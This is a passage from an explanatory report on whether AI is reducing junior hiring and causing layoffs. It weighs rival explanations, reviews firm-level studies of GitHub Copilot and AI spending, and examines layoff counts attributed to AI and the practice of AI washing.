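Lambert and Schindler first tested AI and remote work separately. They estimated that by 2025 the junior share of new hires had fallen about five percentage points more in occupations well above average on either measure than in those well below average. For example, compared with carpenters, about one in 20 new financial analysts was a senior hire who would previously have been a junior one. When they included both measures in the same analysis, the link with remote work remained, while the link with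 AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Companies that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors. The researchers had no equally direct measure of which companies adopted AI.

The Stanford team, however, found that comparing occupations with similar amounts of remote work reduced the gap only a little. AI exposure still predicted lower junior hiring when they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible. The gap also exists in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. One reason for the disagreement may be that the Stanford team identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used seniority based on job titles and work history. Lambert and Schindler's main analysis also looks at who gets hired, not how many young people have jobs.

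The timing also fits poorly with remote work as the cause. Remote work spread in 2020, but Lambert and Schindler date the clear break in junior hiring to late 2022. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, reads their chart as showing a decline from early 2022. If remote work was the cause, companies took about two years to react by either account, perhaps because they took that long to notice that remote beginners were learning slowly, or because the hiring boom hid the problem.

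Deming suggests that remote work may have made junior jobs easier to automate by splitting them into separate digital tasks. If so, holding remote work constant could remove some of AI's effect from the estimate.

### The tax on software research

A change in US tax law raised the upfront tax cost of employing developers from 2022. Companies had been able to deduct research costs, including developers' pay, in the year they spent the money. After the change, they had to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

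The Pragmatic Engineer's *Will US companies hire fewer engineers due to Section 174?* gives the example of a company that earns $1 million and spends it all on developers. It makes no profit, but it can deduct only 10% of the developers' pay in the first year, which leaves a taxable profit of $900,000. At the 21% corporate rate, it owes $189,000, roughly one developer's salary, and has no money left to pay it.

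Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025) found that companies affected by the R&D amortization rule paid about ten percentage points more of their income in tax, and estimated that research spending fell by $18.0 billion in the first year. The rule's effect on jobs is much less certain. Quartz links it to half a million tech layoffs, mainly because they came after it. ITIF's *R&D Amortization Rule in 2017 Tax Law Will Cut U.S. Growth* (2021), published before the rule took effect, forecast a loss of 48,000 jobs, about a tenth of the shortfall in coders that Crane and Soto estimated.

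The rule also can't explain why older developers fared better, since it applied to their higher salaries too. Congress mostly reversed it in 2025, The Pragmatic Engineer reports. Developer postings have recovered since then, which is consistent with a tax effect, but the gap for young workers in exposed jobs has kept widening.

An American tax rule can't be the main cause of the decline in junior hiring and employment, because the decline extends beyond the United States. The junior share of new hires fell to between 8 and 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries Lambert and Schindler studied. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) found that early-career employment also fell in the European Union after 2022, with larger relative declines in groups more exposed to AI.

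### Offshoring

Companies that learned to manage developers working from home could also hire them in cheaper countries. That should reduce US employment in any job that people can do on a computer, and increase it in the countries that receive the work. Offshoring might affect beginners most if companies send simple tasks abroad and keep experienced staff to check the results.

There is little direct evidence on whether offshoring caused the decline. Employment also fell among tellers and receptionists, whose employers need them on site, which suggests that offshoring isn't the whole explanation. The tax rule also discouraged offshoring, because companies had to spread deductions for research abroad over 15 years, longer than for domestic research. Junior hiring fell in Britain, Canada and Australia too, but this doesn't rule out offshoring, since companies there can also send work to cheaper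 countries. A better test would compare young developers' employment at the same companies in the United States and in countries such as India.

### The education mix of exposed jobs

Exposed jobs employ far more graduates than other jobs, so anything bad for graduates in general will look like an effect of AI exposure. For example, students who spent part of their degree in pandemic lockdowns may have learned less. A problem affecting graduates in general is the one explanation that greatly reduces the Stanford estimate. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the uncertainty range then just includes zero. In the larger set of companies with records since 2021, the same comparison cuts the gap from 19 points to 6.

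If AI mainly replaces textbook knowledge, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford suggest, a job's degree requirement partly measures how easily AI can replace a beginner, and holding that requirement constant hides some of AI's effect. If employers turned away from graduates for other reasons, the smaller estimate, which holds the requirement constant, is more accurate. The Stanford team treats the two estimates as the ends of a range. That is fair, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar jobs to compare.

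In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made little difference. In those where fewer than 30% do, young people's employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. A decline in how well graduates are prepared can't explain that second pattern. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *What occupation data show about AI and the young college graduate workforce*, unemployment has also risen among young people with and without degrees, so a problem limited to graduates wouldn't explain the wider weakness.

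### The same thing happened in past recessions

Young workers in these jobs also fell behind after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. Meng and Chen applied today's AI exposure scores to Census Bureau records from 21 states. They measured how much worse young people did in exposed industries than in others, then subtracted the same difference for people aged 35 to 44. The table converts their results to percentages.

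| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative shortfall of young workers in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |

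An ordinary downturn can therefore produce a relative decline as large as the current one. This weakens the argument that only AI could hurt young workers in exposed jobs while sparing older ones. But in both earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. This time their employment has held steady or grown slightly, and employment in other industries has grown for both age groups.

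The current shortfall is also far outside the usual range for periods without a recession. That could mean AI is responsible, or that the companies employing these workers had their own recession. In one test, Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, and shortfalls of this size came up fairly often by chance. It is therefore hard to tell from the records whether the problem is with AI-exposed work or with sectors such as information and finance.

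### What each explanation can account for

| Explanation | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Postings falling from spring 2022 | A gap that kept growing after rates peaked |
| Over-hiring | The tech slump of 2022 and 2023 | Similar gaps outside tech |
| Remote work | A shift towards experienced hires in four countries | A gap in jobs people can't do from home |
| Tax rule | Pressure on small US software companies from 2022 | Declines abroad, and since its reversal |
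| Offshoring | Fewer US openings for computer work | Declines in on-site office jobs |
| Education mix | About half of the Stanford gap | A gap in jobs that few graduates do |
| AI | Growing losses since 2024, mainly where people use AI to automate tasks | Hiring that fell before ChatGPT |

These causes can add up, so even if none of them explains everything alone, AI isn't necessarily the cause. The Stanford gap is about 8 points when interest rates, remote work and education are all held constant, with a range from zero to the full original gap. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, so it is risky to attribute a share of the national decline to AI.

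The recent widening is the best reason to suspect AI. Interest rates have come down from their peak, Congress has reversed most of the tax rule, and companies have had four years to cut their surplus staff. AI tools have improved greatly over the same period. Remote work remains a strong rival explanation, because its effects on training could build up slowly even if the number of people working from home stays the same.

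## What happens to hiring when a company adopts an AI coding tool?

Large companies that adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot cut their hiring of technical workers by an estimated 29%, mostly by taking on fewer junior software engineers. Their total technical workforce didn't clearly shrink. Other studies find that companies using AI hire as many people as before or more, but growing companies also tend to buy AI, which makes its effect on hiring hard to isolate in these studies.

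The 29% comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which followed 5,414 multinational companies from January 2021 to June 2025. They employ 45 million people worldwide, including about 38% of US workers in programming and related jobs such as systems analyst and IT manager. All of them already paid for GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where companies store and review code. GitHub's license records show when each company bought Copilot, and online career profiles collected by the data company Revelio Labs show whom it hired and who left.

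Studies of whole occupations have trouble separating the effect of AI tools on hiring from the effect of higher interest rates. Company data help because companies adopted Copilot at different times, while interest rates rose for all of them at once.

### Growing companies buy AI first

Copilot's version for large companies came out in January 2023, and 62% of the companies in the study had bought it by mid-2025. The adopters were larger and growing faster before it came out. In September 2022 they had 10,754 employees on average, compared with 4,218 at the companies that didn't adopt, and their workforces had grown 10.5% in a year, compared with 5.4%.

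This difference can hide a harmful effect or make it look beneficial. Suppose Copilot lowers a company's growth by two percentage points. A company that would have grown 10% adopts it and grows 8%, while a company that would have grown 5% doesn't adopt it and grows 5%. In a simple comparison, Copilot would appear to add three percentage points of growth. Economists call this problem selection, because companies select themselves into the group that uses AI.

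Measuring how each group changed over time doesn't solve the problem. Adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021 and then cut back sharply in 2022, before they could buy Copilot. Their later hiring looks low compared with the boom, but their headcount looks high because many of the people they hired in the boom stayed. When Raymond and Dillon compared the groups before and after November 2022, adopters' technical hiring fell about 10% relative to other companies, while their technical headcount rose about 7%. A researcher could use the hiring figure to argue that AI destroys jobs, or the headcount figure to argue that it creates them.

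### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

Ideally, researchers would choose at random which companies get Copilot. Raymond and Dillon instead used a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects some companies earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers usually have to approve a new tool before developers can install it, and getting them together takes time. But they already meet GitHub's sales staff about once a year to review the company's existing contract, so the review is a convenient time to buy something else. Before Copilot was available, the share of companies adding ordinary GitHub licenses rose from roughly 10% to 40% around a review.

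The researchers used the review dates on file in December 2022, a month before Copilot's release to large companies. A company with a review in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot months before one with a review in October. If hiring at the two companies would otherwise have changed in the same way, a hiring gap that opens after the February review is probably due to Copilot, since a tech slump that hits both equally wouldn't create one.

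The reviews affected adoption. In the months before a review, about 4% of the companies without Copilot bought it each month, and that share jumped in the month of the review. Companies with early reviews resembled those with later ones in industry, hiring rate and share of software engineers, but they were larger because GitHub's salespeople had originally pursued the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing hiring trends to differ by company size and industry barely changed the results.

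Reviews might still coincide with annual budget decisions that reduce hiring anyway. To check this, Raymond and Dillon looked at the reviews a year earlier, when companies couldn't yet buy Copilot, and found no clear effect on hiring. The check is limited because it covers only two quarters after the review, while most of the fall in hiring after the later reviews came in the third and fourth quarters. After two quarters, hiring was about 3% lower following the earlier reviews and 5% lower following the later ones, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

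Accountants are a better check because nearly all the companies employ them and a general hiring freeze should affect them too. Accountant hiring didn't fall after the reviews.

### From the effect of a review to the effect of Copilot

Four quarters after a review, technical hiring was about 7% lower than it would have been without one. But the review changed the adoption decision at only about a fifth of companies. Some had already bought Copilot, and others still hadn't. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the companies that adopted because of the review must account for the whole fall, so their own fall must be much larger than 7%:

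effect of adopting = effect of a review ÷ increase in adoption = −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

The effects are changes in natural logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when they are small. A change of −0.073 is a 7% fall, and −0.340 is a 29% fall. With a 29% fall, a company that normally hires about 55 technical workers a quarter would hire about 39. The same calculation with monthly data starts from a 7.6% fall and a 19.3-point increase in adoption, and gives a 34% fall.

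The table converts the quarterly results to percentages.

| Four quarters after a review | Effect of a review | Increase in adoption | Implied effect of adopting Copilot | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical hires | −7% | 21.5 points | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | 21.1 points | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | 21.1 points | −15% | −56% to +64% |
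| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5% | 23.8 points | +24% | −22% to +122% |
| Technical workers leaving | +3% | 21.5 points | +17% | −28% to +89% |

The ranges are very wide, and even the range for all technical hires includes a small increase. The 29% figure is therefore a best estimate that later research could easily change. The evidence that hiring fell at all is somewhat stronger, because the monthly 7.6% fall is statistically distinguishable from zero.

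### The fall is concentrated in junior coding jobs

Raymond and Dillon measured how much of each job was coding by having the AI model Claude read descriptions of positions that began before Copilot's release, with the job titles removed. Coding made up 47% of a software engineer's described responsibilities, 36% of an application developer's, 33% of a data engineer's, 19% of an infrastructure engineer's and 5% of a design engineer's. Design engineers mostly work on hardware and physical products.

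Hiring fell among juniors in coding-heavy roles, but it didn't fall more in coding-heavy roles overall or among juniors overall. By the researchers' best estimates, junior hiring declined in all four of the roles with the most coding and rose in all four with the least. After a review, the gap between the two groups was about 16%, one of the study's most precise results. A freeze on engineering budgets doesn't easily explain this gap, because it would presumably have reduced hiring of junior systems engineers too.

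Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the coding-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adoption lowers this to 52%.

This is surprising, because experiments often find that AI tools speed up beginners the most. But companies can also reassign work. In this invented example, Copilot makes everyone 20% faster, the company takes on slightly more work, and senior engineers use the tool for tasks they once gave to juniors.

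| | Before Copilot | After Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the company needs each week | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Tasks each engineer completes | 10 | 12 |
| Tasks for juniors | 400 | 360 |
| Juniors needed | 40 | 30 |
| Tasks for seniors | 600 | 720 |
| Seniors needed | 60 | 60 |

The company needs a quarter fewer juniors even though those juniors are as productive with the tool as the seniors. Raymond and Dillon can't observe who does which tasks, so they can't test this explanation directly. Managers may also have cut hiring because of what they expected Copilot to do, before it saved much time.

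Companies became choosier about experienced software engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, the experienced engineers they hired had on average 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. Companies hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of these jobs they filled internally didn't clearly change. The researchers conclude that experienced hiring held steady overall, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Experienced engineers looking for a new employer may have found fewer openings too.

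The study also provides some of the missing evidence on offshoring. Among companies with staff in India, technical hiring after a review fell by about 6% in India and 3% in the companies' home countries. Both estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference, but they give no sign that Copilot led companies to move hiring to India.

### Why headcount barely moves

A company hires few people in any quarter compared with its existing staff, so headcount changes slowly even when hiring falls sharply, as it did when software job postings collapsed.

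The average company in the study has about 8,300 employees, including 823 technical workers. If it hires 39 technical workers in a quarter instead of 55, the 16 missing hires equal 2% of its technical staff but only 0.2% of all its employees, so the drop would barely show in total headcount.

The effect on the average reviewed company is smaller still, because most companies didn't change their decision about Copilot. The average company hires about four fewer technical workers a quarter, or 16 over a year, which is 2% of its technical staff. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical headcount was 1.6% lower a year after a review, close to the 2% expected from the drop in hiring. But their data are too noisy to distinguish a fall smaller than about 3.5% from chance.

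Adoption could therefore have had a substantial effect on headcount at the companies that adopted, even though the study detected no change. If an average company hired 16 fewer technical workers every quarter and departures stayed the same, after a year it would have 64 fewer than it otherwise would, or 8% of its technical staff. Scaling up the 1.6% estimate in the same way as the hiring figures also gives about 8%, but the margin of error easily includes zero.

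Raymond and Dillon found no clear increase in departures. They can rule out a rise of more than about 12% at the average reviewed company, but for companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, they can't rule out a rise as large as 89%. Their results don't suggest that Copilot led to layoffs, but the study couldn't reliably detect a moderate number of them.

### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

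Actual technical hiring at the companies studied also fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from about 55 to 39 hires a quarter. The match with the estimated effect of adopting Copilot is a coincidence and doesn't mean Copilot caused the whole slump. About half the companies hadn't adopted it by 2024, and those that never did were hiring less too.

Raymond and Dillon offer three estimates of Copilot's share:

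| Assumption | Hires lost per company each quarter | Share of the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Every company responds like the average reviewed company | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot affects only companies that adopted because of a review | 3 | 19% |
| All adopters respond like those that adopted because of a review | 8.1 | 51% |

The highest estimate, 51% of the slump, assumes that companies that rushed to buy Copilot reacted like those that waited for a convenient meeting. Eager buyers might have kept hiring because they had bigger plans for new software, or they might have cut more. Even if the estimate is right, about half the slump would have other causes, such as higher interest rates.

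### Limits of the Copilot study

The data end in June 2025, so most of the evidence concerns code completion and chat rather than agents. Agents can take over more of a junior engineer's work, so their effect on hiring could be larger, unless cheaper software leads companies to build much more of it.

The companies are also large and, on average, 47 years old. A startup can reorganize faster and may use the time it saves to expand. The study measures hiring at companies that adopt Copilot, not employment in the whole economy. Some graduates may find jobs elsewhere, but if Copilot helps a company win customers from its competitors, the competitors may hire fewer people too.

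Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond acknowledges a Microsoft fellowship. Microsoft could benefit from evidence that Copilot saves labor, but evidence that it reduces jobs for graduates would be bad publicity, so it isn't clear which result would suit the company. The connection also gave the researchers access to records of exactly when each company bought the tool, which most studies of AI and jobs lack.

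### Companies that spend heavily on AI grow faster

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) has the most optimistic result. It matches payments through Ramp, a provider of company cards and bill payment, with Revelio's career profiles for 21,559 US companies. It counts a company as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

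They then divided adopters by how much they spent per employee. In the third that spent the most, headcount over the next two years was on average 10.2% higher than at comparable companies that hadn't yet adopted. Entry-level headcount was 12% higher, and the number of entry-level engineers about 6% higher. The other adopters showed no clear change. The 10% figure therefore applies only to the heavy spenders, about 30% of the adopters in the analysis, although SIEPR's brief at one point gives it as the growth of companies adopting AI in general.

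Selection bias is a serious problem here because companies that spent heavily on AI had only 27 employees on average, and the typical one was already growing by 8.9% a year, compared with 1.6% for companies that never adopted it. To address this, Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with companies that would adopt later and spend similar amounts. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between companies that buy AI and those that don't, but not for whatever made a company buy it in a particular month.

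Suppose two similar startups each raise $5 million from investors, one in 2024 and the other in 2025. Each spends the money on new staff and AI subscriptions. In 2024, the first adopts AI and grows while the second does neither, so AI appears to cause the growth, although the investment paid for both the AI and the new staff. Venture capitalists back 34% of the adopters in the study and less than 10% of the other companies, so this pattern could be common.

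The size of the effect also suggests that something besides AI contributed to the hiring. After 18 months, heavy spenders had about 32% more staff than the comparison suggests they would have had without AI. At a company of 27 people, that is almost nine extra employees. Such a company would initially have spent around $900 a month on AI, and it is hard to believe that this alone led to so many hires.

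Headcount at heavy spenders already differed from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months the researchers checked before adoption. Their result for the information sector is more convincing, because it shows 13.4% growth and no such differences before adoption. Even there, new funding could explain why companies bought AI and hired people at the same time.

Some of the results are closer to Raymond and Dillon's than the headline suggests. At the companies that spent less on AI, which were larger and averaged 193 employees, entry-level workers' share of staff fell by half a percentage point. Headcount also leaves out freelancers. Kharazian and colleagues cite earlier work by Stevens in which companies that relied heavily on online freelancers spent less on them as they bought more AI.

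### Another Copilot study finds more junior hiring

Selection explains less of the results in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, by Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026). The paper found that companies with Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. The researchers, from LinkedIn and GitHub, followed tens of thousands of companies over six years, according to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*.

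If growing companies bought Copilot first, they would have hired more engineers with or without it. But in Raymond and Dillon's sample, a simple before-and-after comparison also showed adopters hiring about 5% fewer technical workers. This selection effect could explain the difference between the two samples' results only if it worked differently in each, which is possible because they cover different companies and years.

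The two studies also measure hiring differently. The number of hires can fall without changing whether a company hires anyone. For example, a company that cuts its monthly hiring from 20 engineers to 12 still hires at least one. Raymond and Dillon found fewer hires after contract reviews but no clear change in whether companies hired anyone. Both studies could be right if Copilot leads some small companies to hire their first engineer while large companies hire fewer.

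The new engineers in Baird and colleagues' study listed about 5% more skills outside programming and no fewer coding skills. This fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that demand shifts towards jobs that combine coding with other work.

### Total job postings can hide a change in the mix

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), two Federal Reserve economists found no sign that companies or industries using more AI advertised fewer jobs between September 2023 and November 2025. Their company data cover more than a million employers. They measured a company's AI adoption by the share of its earlier job ads that asked for experience with AI or machine learning.

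Companies with more of these ads posted slightly more jobs the next month, but the difference disappeared within a year. We would expect this pattern if companies advertise for AI specialists when they are expanding overall. Liu and Webber say the link probably isn't causal. Their measure, like Hosseini and Lichtinger's, misses companies that use AI but never mention it in a job ad.

They counted all of a company's postings together, so they could easily have missed a fall in coding jobs. In Raymond and Dillon's data, postings for technical jobs fell about 14% after a contract review, though the estimate is imprecise. If one in eight of a company's postings is technical, a 14% fall in those postings reduces the total by less than 2%, and a few extra postings for salespeople would offset that. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who looked at junior workers separately, did find a decline.

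In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to classify the tasks in 9.4 million US job ads by whether AI could speed them up. From the third quarter of 2023, the ads shifted away from tasks that AI could speed up. About 52% of the shift came from advertising different jobs and 39% from changing the tasks within similar jobs, with the rest due to the two happening together. Wang and colleagues don't know which employers were using AI, so they can't show that AI caused the shift.

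## Are the layoffs blamed on AI caused by AI?

Employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the United States between January and November 2026. AI probably caused some of them. But companies behind some of the best-known announcements also had heavy losses, impatient investors or too many staff left over from the pandemic. Executives also report far more large cuts made because of what they expect AI to do than because of what it already does.

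### How Challenger counts job cuts

No government agency counts jobs lost to AI, so journalists mostly use figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help departing employees find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. It began tracking AI as a reason in 2023.

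Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, including 178,450 at technology companies, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers across all industries attributed 142,393 cuts to AI. Challenger's tables list industries and reasons separately, so they don't show how many of the AI cuts were in tech. In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, but tech companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason, so at least two-thirds of that month's AI cuts were outside tech.

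*Challenger Report May 2026* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) counts each job cut under only one reason, since the numbers for the different reasons add up exactly to the total. Suppose a company loses customers and also expects AI to take over some of the work of the people it lets go. If all its cuts go under one heading, either all of them or none are counted as AI cuts. The AI heading is also broad. Fortune (2024) described it as covering both cuts where the technology had replaced tasks and cuts meant to free up resources for hiring people with AI experience.

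Many of these cuts have not happened yet, and some may never happen. The count includes workers who will accept early retirement. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) warns that the count doesn't separate cuts planned for the near future from those planned for years ahead, or layoffs from positions that companies will leave empty when someone resigns. The count also misses jobs that companies eliminate in small batches.

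### One company's plan for 2030

Job cuts attributed to AI rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. Much of the increase seems to come from the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G), which plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. P&G had earlier said it had 52,000 employees in those areas across 35 countries, according to the Austrian magazine trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026).

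The top of P&G's range is 30 percent of 52,000, or 15,600 cuts. Challenger recorded 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger lists some cuts under a company's headquarters instead of where the jobs are, so it probably counted the top of P&G's range in full. If it attributed all of those cuts to AI, one plan covering four years and many countries made up about three-quarters of November's AI cuts.

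P&G doesn't seem to need an excuse for layoffs, because its sales grew 4% in the quarter to September, excluding acquisitions and currency changes. But the cuts are part of a long-running effort to lower supply-chain costs, and they include contractors, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). Product supply means manufacturing and logistics, so some of the work will presumably go to machines that have little to do with chatbots or coding agents. Challenger lists automation separately, but employers attributed only 1,353 job cuts to it in the first five months of the year, compared with 87,714 to AI.

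A few large announcements can sharply change the number of layoffs blamed on AI in any month. That number reached a record 38,579 in May and had fallen by 97% by October. Changes in the technology don't explain a drop that large, so the monthly figure is a poor guide to how fast AI is displacing people.

### The AI total is small next to ordinary layoffs

The 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in eleven months equal about one in 1,100 of the 159 million payroll jobs in the United States, even if all the cuts were made there and have already happened.

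Employers also lay off many people in ordinary times. The government counted 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). Cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month, or 0.8% of that total. Employers hired even more people, taking on 5.4 million in October, or about 174,000 a day, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

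This comparison doesn't prove that AI causes fewer than 1% of layoffs. Challenger counts an average of 63,000 cuts a month for all reasons combined, only about 4% of official layoffs. Most employers never explain their layoffs in public, and AI may have caused some of those too. Applying Challenger's 21% to all 1.6 million layoffs would be equally wrong, because a restaurant that lets two cooks go has little in common with a software company that announces a restructuring.

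A large wave of AI layoffs should show up in the overall layoff rate, and so far it hasn't. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the rate held steady in October, when finance and professional services, both heavily exposed to AI, led the growth in job openings. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, as saying that the data don't show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

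Challenger's totals also give some reason for doubt. Between January and November 2023, employers announced 686,860 cuts, almost as many as in the same months of 2026. Yet going by the firm's cumulative figures, they attributed only about 17,000 cuts to AI in 2023 and 2024 combined. If AI were adding layoffs to the usual number, the total should have grown. Other causes of layoffs may have declined as AI's effect grew, since 2023 was a bad year for tech companies. Or employers may be giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

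Layoffs attributed to AI are also too few to explain the slowdown in coding jobs. Challenger has recorded 214,218 of them since 2023. Even if every worker laid off had been a coder, these layoffs would account for less than half of the 500,000 jobs that Crane and Soto estimate are missing. That fits the evidence that companies adjust mainly by hiring less.

### AI can cost jobs without doing the work

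Layoffs that a company blames on AI may have causes other than software taking over the employees' work. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) distinguish several in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. The table sorts them by whether the jobs would still exist without AI.

| What happens | Would the jobs exist without AI? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the employees' work | Probably | Nespresso, by its own account to New York State |
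| The company moves money from payroll to AI | Probably, at least for now | IBM and SAP, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe them |
| Customers use AI instead of the company's product | Probably | Chegg (homework help) and Stack Overflow |
| The company has other reasons and blames AI | No | Snap, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |

Moving money from payroll to AI may be common in tech. In April, Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, according to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). The firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for June also describes tech companies as automating roles and shifting budgets towards AI.

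Narayanan and Kapoor consider this ordinary restructuring when the company sells AI, because it is moving staff to its fastest-growing product. That description is fair, but the AI boom still caused these layoffs, even though they aren't evidence that AI can do the work. If investment in AI slowed, companies might put some of the money back into payroll.

Jobs lost because customers left are harder to get back. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, disappeared through automation. Others, such as telegraph operator, became obsolete because people stopped needing the service. A test of whether AI can perform each of a worker's tasks would not detect this kind of loss.

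### Block, Snap and Intuit

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Narayanan and Kapoor examine three companies whose layoffs the press linked to AI in the first half of 2026.

Block, which makes the payment apps Square and Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI was "enabling a new way of working" with "smaller and flatter teams" and pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025. Later reporting showed that Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team who turned down a 75% raise and quit, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone with "very limited gains in productivity".

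This is good evidence that AI was not the only reason, but it may still have played a part. A company with too many staff may decide how many people to lay off based on what its managers think the tools can do. Takeda saw the tools in use, but only on one team.

Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, which he said generated 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and its shares had fallen more than 30% in 2026. About 150 of the cuts were in the augmented reality division, across many kinds of jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI had been the reason, Snap would have cut programmers and other workers exposed to AI throughout the company. That test is sensible, but the other 850 or so cuts may have followed a different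 pattern.

Spiegel's 65% figure is weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs. Coding made up less than half of software engineers' responsibilities in the job descriptions that Raymond and Dillon studied, so AI writing 65% of a company's code doesn't mean the company can spare 65% of its engineers.

Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the press, rather than the company, attributed the cuts to AI. Its chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing management layers and jobs that mostly involved coordination. This denial also deserves some skepticism, because a chief executive who has just signed two AI deals might not want to be known for replacing people.

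Narayanan and Kapoor write that they did not pick these cases selectively and found the same pattern in every story about AI-driven software layoffs they examined. But they describe only three, and their essay argues that AI won't cause mass layoffs. Famous companies whose share price depends on looking modern may also have more reason to exaggerate AI's role than a regional insurer that quietly closes a claims office.

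### What managers say about their own explanations

Some managers admit to AI washing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders respond better to it than to financial constraints.

The managers who admitted this were not necessarily lying about AI's role. A manager whose company is short of money and also uses AI to get by with fewer people could stress AI without making anything up. The 59% is also a share of managers, not layoffs, so it doesn't mean that 59% of the cuts attributed to AI had other causes.

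J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, asks companies preparing AI layoffs whether they have a tested AI application ready to do the work. Nine times out of ten, Gownder says, they don't and haven't started building one. This is one analyst's experience with an unknown number of companies. The lack of an application is also stronger evidence that AI isn't ready to replace workers in customer service or claims handling, where it has to connect to a company's own systems, than in programming, where developers can start using a coding agent the same day.

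### New York's checkbox

New York is the only place where employers have had to tell the government whether technology contributed to a large layoff. Since March 2025, the state's layoff notice has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" played a part, according to the National Law Review. Employers that check it must also name the technology.

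More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none checked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, New York's labor department told Narayanan and Kapoor. Its layoffs affected 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by notices over the period, or 0.2%. In Challenger's national count, employers attributed 22% of cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026. The figures cover different places and periods, but that can hardly explain a hundredfold difference.

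Some of the difference probably arises because companies are addressing different audiences. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes that telling the state that software has replaced people can damage a company's reputation. Telling investors about AI, however, can make a layoff look like progress. A company therefore has reason to mention AI in a press release but leave the box blank when it reports to the state. The incentives may also have changed over time. In early 2024, Andrew Challenger told Fortune that his firm was "certainly undercounting" AI layoffs because companies wanted to avoid the headlines.

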